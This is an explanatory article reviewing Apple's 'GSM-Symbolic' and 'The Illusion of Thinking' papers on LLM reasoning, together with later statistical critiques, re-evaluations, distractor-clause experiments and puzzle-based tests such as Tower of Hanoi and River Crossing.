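# Apple's "GSM-Symbolic" and "The Illusion of Thinking": two linked critiques of reasoning in language models

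## What did the GSM-Symbolic paper test, and what did it find?

In October 2024 and June 2025, researchers at Apple published two papers on how well large language models (LLMs) reason. An LLM is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMs on school mathematics and reported that small changes to a question lowered their scores. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by a partly overlapping team, tested them on puzzles of adjustable size. Both papers examine whether an LLM that solves a problem is reasoning or reproducing solution steps from its training data.

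The first paper starts from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) because language models then still struggled with multi-step arithmetic. According to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*, scores rose from 35% for OpenAI's GPT-3, about three years before the Apple study, to 95% for the best models of late 2024.

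Some of that rise came from a change in prompting. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make a large model write out such steps. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K.

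Some of the rise could also come from data contamination, which inflates a model's score because its training data contains test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes: developers' scraping tools may pick up the test files themselves, or blog posts and teaching materials that go through the solutions. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrased questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies also spread quickly across forums and code repositories, so developers have trouble keeping even a new test out of later training data. GSM8K had been public for three years by the time of the Apple study. A single score on a fixed set of questions can't show whether a model has learned the method or memorized the answers.

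### From 100 questions to 5,000

The Apple team picked 100 questions at random from the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template by replacing its names and numbers with variables. In one original question, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, 62 toys in all. The task is to find how many balls are in the tube (62 − 48 = 14). In the template, Sophie's name can change and the nephew can be a cousin or a brother. The quantities vary within set ranges, as long as the parts add up to the total.

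The team generated 50 versions of each template, for a total of 5,000 questions, and arranged them into 50 test sets of 100. They manually checked ten samples from every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

They then tested 25 models: 21 with openly available weights, from the Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Llama families, and four from OpenAI. The open models were modest in size even for 2024. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, class all but one of them as small. Every prompt asked for a step-by-step solution and gave eight solved GSM8K questions before the new one. The team also set the models to choose the likeliest next piece of text every time, an option that OpenAI's o1 models did not offer. This setting removes most of the randomness from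 the other models' answers, so a difference in their results between two test sets comes from the questions and not from luck in generating the text.

Mirzadeh and colleagues base this design on a definition of logical reasoning as a process in which an agent, human or machine, uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. The novelty requirement separates reasoning from recalling a solution or imitating steps seen before. They connect the definition to length generalization, which means applying known steps to larger inputs, and to the skills of breaking a problem into parts and combining steps. The definition doesn't specify how new a goal has to be. A GSM8K question with fresh numbers is only slightly new, since the steps stay the same, and the paper's later experiments depart further from the original questions.

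For those experiments, the team altered the templates. GSM-M1 removes one clause from a question, GSM-P1 adds one and GSM-P2 adds two. GSM-NoOp adds a clause that looks relevant but should not change the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models, as reported by Mirzadeh and colleagues. Figures for the generated questions are averages over the 50 test sets. Gemma2-9b-it is a small Google model, and Phi-3-mini is a small Microsoft model. OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the strongest general models of 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which is an LLM trained to write out long reasoning before it answers.

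| Model (2024) | GSM8K, full test | GSM8K, the 100 originals | M1 | GSM-Symbolic | P1 | P2 | NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 85.3 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 96.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

### New names and new numbers

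Scores varied across the 50 test sets, although all of them called for the same reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the range of scores on the new versions. One explanation the authors offer is that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data (contamination), which would tend to raise scores on those questions.

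The size of the gap varied widely between models. GPT-4o scored 0.3 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the full GSM8K test, an early Mistral model 9.2 points lower and Microsoft's Phi-2 14.6 points lower. The paper reports a drop for every model, but its full results include exceptions. Llama3-8b rose from 55.8% on the full GSM8K test to 74.6% on GSM-Symbolic. Compared with scores on just the 100 GSM8K questions that the templates came from, o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5% and Llama3-8b-instruct from 74.0% to 74.6%.

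To find out which changes mattered, the team changed the names alone, then the numbers alone, then both. Gemma2-9b-it scored 87.0% on the originals, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. Of the six models whose results the paper charts, five scored slightly higher with new names than on the originals. Four of the six scored lower with new numbers, so the abstract's statement that performance declines when only the numbers change holds for most of the charted models, but not all. Phi-3-medium scored 89.0% on the originals, with new names and with new numbers, but 82.5% with both. Llama3-8b-instruct's score changed little in any condition. The differences are also only a few percentage points, and both Ivanova and colleagues and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) dispute that they are enough to support the paper's conclusion.

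The new numbers may have been harder to calculate with, but arithmetic errors alone don't come close to explaining Gemma2-9b-it's 41.8% accuracy on GSM-P2. The total in the toy template ranges from 100 to 500, compared with 62 in the original question about Sophie, and the researchers acknowledge that their versions have more three-digit answers than GSM8K does. To check the effect, they extracted the equations from the model's written solutions. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K, 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic and 97.1% on GSM-P2. If a P2 question takes five calculations, around 14% of solutions would contain at least one arithmetic error.

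### More clauses

One of the paper's examples shows how the difficulty rises. A phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. GSM-M1 removes the cheaper rate, which leaves a single multiplication and an answer of $36. GSM-P1 adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. GSM-P2 also gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the answer to $18.

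Most models got worse with each increase in the number of clauses. Gemma2-9b-it went from 84.4% to 79.1%, then 68.1%, then 41.8%, and its results also varied more from set to set. Mirzadeh and colleagues stress that accuracy falls faster and faster, although they argue that the work grows only roughly in line with the number of clauses. This fits their view that the models match patterns and have more trouble matching longer ones.

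This model's accuracy does fall faster as clauses are added. If each extra clause had reduced its correct answers by the same proportion as the first one did, it would have scored about 74% on P1 and 69% on P2. But the clauses may not be equally hard. In the phone example, the last one requires a comparison with a threshold and then a percentage calculation, while the earlier ones only split the call into more stretches. "GSM-Symbolic" also notes that a clause does not always add exactly one step.

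"GSM-Symbolic" also tested whether further training or solved examples would improve scores on harder questions. After fine-tuning on 10,000 P1 questions from separate templates, Phi-3.5-mini did slightly better on P1 and worse on P2. Putting solved P1 questions in the prompt did not raise P2 scores either. The authors took this as a sign that more training data would not improve reasoning, a broad conclusion to draw from one small model and one kind of question.

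The strongest models did far better. GPT-4o still answered 88.0% of P2 questions correctly, and o1-preview's score barely changed, from 93.6% with a clause removed to 94.0% with two added.

### A clause that changes nothing

The best-known result comes from GSM-NoOp. In the paper's example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

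Every model lost accuracy on questions like this. The "65%" in the paper's abstract refers to Phi-3-mini's fall from 83.7% on GSM8K to 18.0%, a drop of 65.7 percentage points. Relative to its original score, the loss is closer to 78%. Changing the names and numbers had already lowered its score by about three points, so the extra clause accounts for nearly all of the fall. GPT-4o lost 32 points and o1-preview lost 17.5.

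Even o1-preview made errors of the same sort. One question lists the current prices of some school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but the model took 10% off every price and answered $261.90. *GSM-Symbolic* suggests that training may be the cause, because if nearly every number in a training problem matters to its solution, a model learns to turn every number into an operation. Another possible explanation is that the extra clauses seem relevant, since a sensible person might also wonder why anyone would mention the small kiwis. The 2026 re-test in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* also raises doubts about how irrelevant such clauses are.

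The team then replaced the usual eight examples with eight solved versions of *the same question*, with different values and without the distracting clause. For the kiwi problem, that would mean eight stories about three days of fruit picking, each ending in the same addition. The model only had to repeat those steps with new numbers. Phi-3-medium's accuracy rose only from 29.4% to 30.2%, and Llama3-8b-instruct's from 18.6% to 19.6%. The prompt had shown the method eight times, so not knowing it could not explain the failures. Eight examples from other NoOp questions, whose solutions ignored the extra clause, did not help either. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the problem was too deep for examples in a prompt to fix.

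Two weaker models improved sharply when given eight solved versions of the same question. Gemma2b rose from 4.7% to 48.3%, and Mistral-7b-v0.1 from 16.2% to 62.5%. "GSM-Symbolic" calls this very notable but does not discuss it further. The result is awkward for the simplest form of the paper's pattern-matching theory, because a model that merely copied the steps in the prompt would answer correctly. The weaker models may have done just that, while the stronger ones responded to the new clause and went wrong. To keep the pattern-matching account, one has to assume that habits from training overrode the pattern in the prompt, which is possible but not shown by the experiment.

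### What the team measured and what it inferred

The team measured the accuracy of 25 models from 2024 on altered school math problems. To explain the scores, the abstract offers the hypothesis that these models cannot perform "genuine logical reasoning" and instead replicate steps from their training data. The conclusion says that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching." Mehrdad Farajtabar, the study's senior author, was firmer in public. The Decoder quotes his summary that the team "found no evidence of formal reasoning in the language models."

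Some of the experiments support that hypothesis better than others. A lower score on new numbers could come from contamination alone, and a model that has memorized some test questions might still be able to reason about others. The irrelevant clauses are better evidence, since leaked answers can't explain why GPT-4o scored 94.9% on freshly generated questions but 63.1% when those questions included an irrelevant clause. Even there, the team inferred pattern matching from the kind of mistakes the models made, without tracing any particular mistake back to training examples.

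o1-preview's steady scores from M1 to P2 do not fit the claim in "GSM-Symbolic" that accuracy falls with difficulty across all models, and the paper's appendix calls the model's performance there robust. "GSM-Symbolic" nevertheless concludes from o1-preview's score of 77.4% on GSM-NoOp that it shared the limitations of the open models. Farajtabar expected more data, parameters and computing power to produce better pattern matchers, though "not necessarily better reasoners." That prediction was about later models, so scores from 2024 could not test it.

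## Have the GSM-Symbolic findings held up?

The first detailed challenge to "GSM-Symbolic" was statistical. In their ICLR Blogposts article, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov used the published scores to work out how many of the differences could be due to chance. Their criticism weakened the claims about new names and numbers but did not affect the result on irrelevant clauses, which later researchers have questioned for a different reason.

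### Variation between test sets

The Apple team found it striking that a model's score varied across the 50 test sets. Ivanova and colleagues replied that some variation is unavoidable unless a model never makes arithmetic mistakes. If a model has the same probability *p* of answering any question correctly, its number of correct answers out of 100 follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is √(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

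Gemma2-9b-it averaged 79.1%, so the formula gives a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 4.1 points. The standard deviation in the Apple study was 2.99 points, so the scores varied less than coin tosses with the same success rate would. The best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, but 50 rounds of such tosses would typically produce a gap of about 18 points.

Ivanova and colleagues think the scores probably vary less than expected because answers to questions from the same template are linked. Every set uses the same 100 templates, and some templates are easier than others. In the extreme case, a model that always solved 79 of them and never solved the other 21 would score 79 on every set.

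The critics apply the same formula to the harder questions, where scores varied more as clauses were added. The binomial standard deviation is largest at 50% accuracy, so a model whose accuracy drops from 84.4% to 41.8% should have more variable scores whatever caused the drop. This explains only part of the increase in variation. For Gemma2-9b-it on GSM-P2, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.9 points, but the Apple team reported 6.0. Independent answers to 100 questions should not vary that much, and the critics do not pursue the discrepancy.

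Mirzadeh and colleagues answered in the version of their paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, by rejecting the coin-toss model. They argue that when only the names in a question change, an ideal reasoner will either solve every version or fail every version. They compare it to a student who has mastered grade-school math but knows no high-school math. On a test with ten questions of each kind, a coin-toss model predicts an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, but this student would score 10 every time. Gemma2-9b did not come close to this consistency, even when only the names had changed.

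The reply is right that a single value of *p* hides a lot, and giving different answers to a renamed question is a weakness. But people would fail to meet this standard too. The Apple team concedes that humans vary and believes the variation is "extremely small", but offers no data on it. A careless reasoner would also fail the test, so failing it doesn't show that a model is matching patterns. The names-only experiment also doesn't support the claim that accuracy *declines*, since most of the models charted there scored slightly higher with new names than with the original ones.

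### The drop from GSM8K

Whether models do worse on the new versions depends on how reliable their scores on the original questions are. Gemma2-9b-it got 87 of the 100 original questions right, but it might have scored a few points higher or lower on another 100 of equal difficulty. The method that Ivanova and colleagues used gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 92% for that score, and the model's average of 79.1% on the new versions falls just inside it.

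They then tested each model separately, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Three of the 25 did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), and Llama3-8b did significantly better. The other 21 showed no significant difference.

Small drops across many models can still be evidence of a decline when taken together, so they also pooled the results. Because many of the 25 models are closely related, they chose one from each of seven groups, first the largest versions and then the smallest. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this lopsided if the models were equally good on both sets. It was 0.047 for the larger models and 0.078 for the smaller ones, which is weak evidence of a decline. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a decline either, because with only 100 original questions, this kind of test would usually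 miss a real drop of four or five points.

The Apple team had used a more lenient test, which treats the original score as exact. Gemma2-9b-it's drop of 7.9 points is about 19 standard errors by that test, but only about two once the uncertainty in its original score of 87% is included. In the ICLR version, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

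The lenient test is hard to defend as support for that main point. It is reasonable for a claim about these exact 100 questions, but the abstract's claim is about how LLMs reason in general, so the original questions have to count as a sample.

### Larger numbers

Even if the decline in accuracy is real, harder arithmetic could explain it. In the toy-counting template, the answer is the number of bouncy balls, which ranges from 85 to 200. The answer to the original question is 14, so the template can't generate that question, and its larger numbers make the sums harder.

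To estimate how much this matters, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models got plain additions right as the numbers grew. They used the results to predict how often each model would get all three of the toy question's calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 82.1% with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points across the benchmark. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. Because the estimate comes from a single template, it shows only that larger numbers could explain much of the drop for some models.

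Mirzadeh and colleagues respond that modern models handle numbers of this size well. They gave Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium at least 1,000 calculations for each operation and answer length, and both models were nearly perfect at addition and subtraction up to four digits. However, the critics had predicted a sizable effect for Phi-3.5-mini, which is much smaller than Phi-3-medium.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

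In May 2026, Dominika Długosz, Arlindo Oliveira and Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez repeated the main experiment with 20 of the original open-weight models. Their paper, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, also uses a statistical method better suited to the data. Their mixed-effects model gives each template its own difficulty and then estimates one shift for going from an original question to a new version:

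log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + adjustment for the template + shift for a new version

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The method treats a hard template as hard in both versions, which accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. To see how much the result depended on the choice of templates, the researchers redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times and estimated the shift again each time.

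The shift was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. Running 20 tests makes a few false positives likely, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant. Still, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was about five points. This pattern is hard to dismiss as noise in individual models, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models were tested on versions of the same 100 original questions, and anything unusual about those questions would affect every model at once.

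The re-run also casts doubt on some of the original figures. The Apple paper lists the same average and standard deviation on GSM-Symbolic for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version (25.6 ± 3.25), and likewise for the two versions of Llama3-8b (74.6 ± 2.94). Different models are very unlikely to match so precisely, so these may be copying errors. Długosz and colleagues measured 47.7% for Gemma-7b and 47.4% for Llama3-8b. They suggest that changes in model versions or small differences in prompts could explain such gaps. If the original entries are wrong, two of the four significant differences in the 2025 critique disappear or change direction, because in the re-run Gemma-7b barely declined and Llama3-8b got worse instead of better.

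The researchers confirmed that the new questions contain larger integers than the originals. When they added number size to their statistical model, the decline stopped being significant for four of the eight affected models, though number size didn't necessarily explain the whole decline in each case. For Phi-3.5-mini, adjusting for number size raised the estimated odds of a right answer on a new version from 0.33 to 0.59 times the odds on an original, a substantial change that fits the earlier prediction about its arithmetic. For Gemma-2b, the ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. Most of its estimated decline remained, but the estimate was no longer precise enough to be statistically significant.

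Next, they rewrote the eight solved examples in the prompt in four ways, two in ordinary language and two as Python code. With code, the computer does the arithmetic. Phi-2's performance still declined with both ordinary-language prompts but not with code, which suggests it had trouble with calculation. Llama3-8b often gave no answer in the new ordinary-language formats.

For two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. Both declined significantly only with the original prompt, and number size had no significant effect on their accuracy with that prompt. The researchers reached this explanation by elimination, and they say they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting. Gemma2-9b's scores are consistent with that alternative. With a prompt that set out the given facts, the goal and the solution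 under separate headings, its accuracy rose from 61.1% to 71.2% on the new versions and from 69.0% to 72.0% on the originals.

They did not re-test the questions with extra clauses. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) did test GSM-P1, which adds one relevant clause to each question. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 76.1%, close to the 11-point drop in the Apple study. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model that the Apple team had not tested, fell only from 95.0% to 91.2%. Longer questions therefore do seem to reduce accuracy, but only modestly in a stronger model.

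### Are the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

The statistical critics agreed with Apple on GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for all 25 models. When they pooled seven models, the p-value was 0.016, the lowest their test can give for that number.

The objection here is that a solver may reasonably take a clause like the one about the small kiwis to be part of the problem. This applies more strongly to another example in the ICLR version, in which someone buys ten loaves of sourdough at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. The solver must find how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. That is a mistake on a strict reading, but the word "if" makes the donation sound like part of the calculation.

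In March 2026, independent experimenters tested this objection on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses, of which 945 were usable. Across all 945, the drop in accuracy was close to the one Apple had reported. They then had GPT-5.5 label each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labelled only 117 as truly irrelevant, and on questions with those clauses the models lost between 0 and 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

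One clause that passed described a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller order. In one that failed, a later review counted three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. A solver could reasonably change the score because of that review, so it would be unfair to mark the change as a reasoning error.

The re-test shows that ambiguity can produce a drop as large as Apple's, but not how much of Apple's own drop came from ambiguity, because nobody outside Apple could audit the original clauses. The two auditing models also often disagreed about which clauses were ambiguous. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36%. Their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the drop was near zero whichever model did the filtering. A more serious problem is that a model may label a clause ambiguous because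 the clause tends to mislead it. Screening would then remove the questions that models get wrong, including some that people would find clear. Human auditors would have made the result more convincing.

### Other tests with distracting information

Qu and Gomes relied more on human judgment. For each template, Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three clauses, and a person picked one that was plausible but made no difference to the answer. They also wrote two kinds of neutral clause as controls. One used the same numbers as the distracting clause in a context with no bearing on the calculation, and the other had no digits. The table shows the change in accuracy from GSM-Symbolic, in percentage points, when the models reasoned step by step.

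| Model | Neutral clause, no digits | Neutral clause with numbers | Distracting clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.0 | −5.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | −0.3 | −7.6 | −30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −0.5 | −2.1 | −15.6 |

Extra length barely reduced accuracy. A stray number reduced it somewhat, and a clause that seemed to call for an operation reduced it far more. Gemma2-9b-it's 30-point drop is still only about half the 57 points it lost in Apple's test. The two tests used different prompts as well as different clauses, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on how the test is written.

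Qu and Gomes also looked for where in the model the error arises. They took questions that Llama-3.3-70B solved with a neutral clause but got wrong with a distracting one. Then, at one layer at a time, they replaced the model's internal representation of the distracting question with that of the neutral one. Up to layer 22 of 80, the swap fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments had linked the layers in between to choosing which operations to perform, so Qu and Gomes concluded that the distracting clause corrupts the model's plan for solving the problem.

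They then examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Doubling the output of 134 heads that tended to suppress the mistaken step fixed 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads. Qu and Gomes see a local fault in an otherwise orderly process, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has no such process. Their result doesn't settle the dispute over ambiguity, however, because a model that took the clause to be relevant, rightly or wrongly, would also make its mistake when choosing operations.

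*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by generating problems from known graphs of linked quantities and inserting distractors at controlled points. The distractors still led models to choose wrong solution paths and make more arithmetic errors. Training on problems with strong distractors improved the models' results, even on kinds of problems outside the training set. This counts against the Apple team's suggestion that fine-tuning can't easily fix the weakness.

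Reasoning models also seem vulnerable to distractors. In *DAGGER* (2026), a study of math problems in Bangla, distractors lowered their scores by 14 to 20 points, a smaller drop than for standard models. The reasoning models also used about five times as much text. *BanglaMATH* (2025), which has only 60 handmade problems, reports that the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 falls as distractors are added.

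The broadest test is *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), which gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage. The problems were private, so the models could not have memorized them. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Asking for an explanation raised scores but did not shrink the drop, and models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, so most readers can't judge how irrelevant the passages are. The study also lacked a neutral passage of the same length, the control Qu and Gomes used to separate the effect of distraction from that of extra text.

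## What did "The Illusion of Thinking" test, and how did its authors answer objections?

"GSM-Symbolic" altered questions from a public benchmark. For their June 2025 paper, Shojaee and colleagues instead used puzzles, which they could enlarge piece by piece without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move, including those in solutions a model tried while reasoning, so the team could see where an attempt went wrong. The tests focused on reasoning models. The earlier paper had included only two of these, o1-preview and o1-mini.

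The team later revised the paper and added an appendix, A.1, that responds to critics. The revision also changed some experiments, so a few numbers appear in only one version.

### Four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player can move only the top disk of a stack and cannot place a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

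Checker Jumping starts with *n* red checkers on the left of a row, *n* blue ones on the right and an empty space between them. The colors have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other color, but it can't move back. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 with four checkers of each color.

In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two people for up to three pairs and three people for larger groups. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings. In the last puzzle, Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target stack by moving one top block at a time.

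Any legal sequence of moves that reached the goal counted as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest, but a single illegal move made the answer wrong. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. According to the revised version, each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. With 25 attempts, a measured accuracy of 50% could easily be off by 20 points, which is precise enough to tell near-perfect results from failure but not to locate an exact threshold.

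### Three ranges of difficulty

Both versions report the same overall pattern. Standard models did better on the smallest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. On larger puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call accuracy collapse. In the revised version, the collapse on Hanoi starts at seven or eight disks.

Reasoning models wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the collapse they began to write fewer, although they were far from the token limit. The team also examined Claude's reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to find the correct solution late, and past the collapse it found none.

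The revised version illustrates this "overthinking" with a two-disk puzzle, for which Claude repeats the same correct three-move solution six times. Some of the repetition had a good reason, because Claude quotes a garbled description of the goal that leaves out the larger disk and keeps returning to it.

Solution length did not predict failure across puzzles. In the paper's first version, Claude with thinking was near-perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It could go wrong as early as the fourth or fifth move in River Crossing, yet it often made about 100 correct moves on ten-disk Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the model had little to memorize. They did not check any training data.

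The puzzles also require different kinds of work. Someone who knows the rule for Hanoi can use it to find each move without searching, but River Crossing requires a search for a safe group to send. The revised version replies that an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has a far smaller search space than eight-disk Hanoi. But the size of the search space matters only if the solver has to search, and knowing the Hanoi rule makes that unnecessary.

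Another experiment gave the models the solution algorithm in the prompt. In the first version of the paper, this did not help on Hanoi, and the collapse came at about the same puzzle size. The models might already have known that algorithm, so the revised version adds a test on Checker Jumping, which also showed no meaningful gain. Appendix A.1 describes both tasks as requiring only execution, but the Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves one after another and backtracks from dead ends. Following it is still a search, and may take far more steps than the solution itself. The Hanoi result is stronger evidence because its algorithm leads straight to the answer.

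### Output limits and code

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves for 12 disks takes around 41,000 tokens, but one for 13 takes around 82,000 and exceeds the limit.

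The collapse starts much earlier. A list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and in the corrected version of the comment, Lawsen concedes that the limit itself can't be the cause. Lawsen suggests instead that models choose to stop, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version. They also note in Appendix A.1 that the first error comes early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks, though they give around move 50 in another appendix of the same version. The early error is a good answer to Lawsen, because a model that merely cut its list short would have made no illegal moves before the cut.

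Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with shorter answers. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

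Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy", though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The full solution has 32,767 moves, which would have taken about 330,000 tokens to list.

In Appendix A.1, the Apple team replies that using tools doesn't show reasoning. It compares the models to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand, even though the teacher already knows the answers and wants to test understanding. The programs do show that the models had the general method, which weakens any claim that they failed because they lacked it. But the method is probably in their training data, as the team notes, so the models may have recalled it.

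### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging finding was that some River Crossing puzzles in the first version were impossible. A three-person boat can't get six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules, but the team still scored the models as failing them.

The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. According to Appendix A.1, larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure. The appendix does not plainly state that the original cases had no solution, but it correctly notes that the models were already mostly failing at three pairs, where a solution exists.

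Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. A four-seat boat makes the puzzle easier than the number of pairs suggests, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back without separating anyone from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings and no search, which supports Apple's decision to leave such cases out.

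Gemini's results with the smaller boats are more of a problem for Apple's conclusion. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Apple used for three pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work. The failure at three pairs therefore seems to reflect the models Apple tested rather than a limit of reasoning models in general.

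Many newer models still do poorly on River Crossing. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested often collapsed on the puzzle between difficulty levels 2 and 6. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were the exceptions.

Lawsen also objected to the Blocks World prompt. The first version asked for the *minimum* sequence of moves, which can be much harder to find than one that merely works, although the simulator accepted either. The revised version removed the word "minimum" from the prompt, but Appendix A.1 does not discuss the change.

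### Accumulated errors

A long solution can fail even if a model rarely makes a mistake. If each move is correct with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of getting all *t* moves right is *p*ᵗ. The table applies this formula to three of the puzzles.

| Accuracy per move | River Crossing, 3 pairs (11 moves) | Hanoi, 5 disks (31 moves) | Hanoi, 8 disks (255 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
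| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 77% |
| 99% | 90% | 73% | 8% |
| 97.5% | 76% | 46% | 0.2% |
| 76% | 5% | 0.02% | about 0% |

A model that gets 99% of its moves right would rarely solve eight-disk Hanoi but would usually solve River Crossing with three pairs, so accumulated error can't by itself explain the River Crossing failure. To fail 95% of the time over 11 moves, a model would have to get about one move in four wrong.

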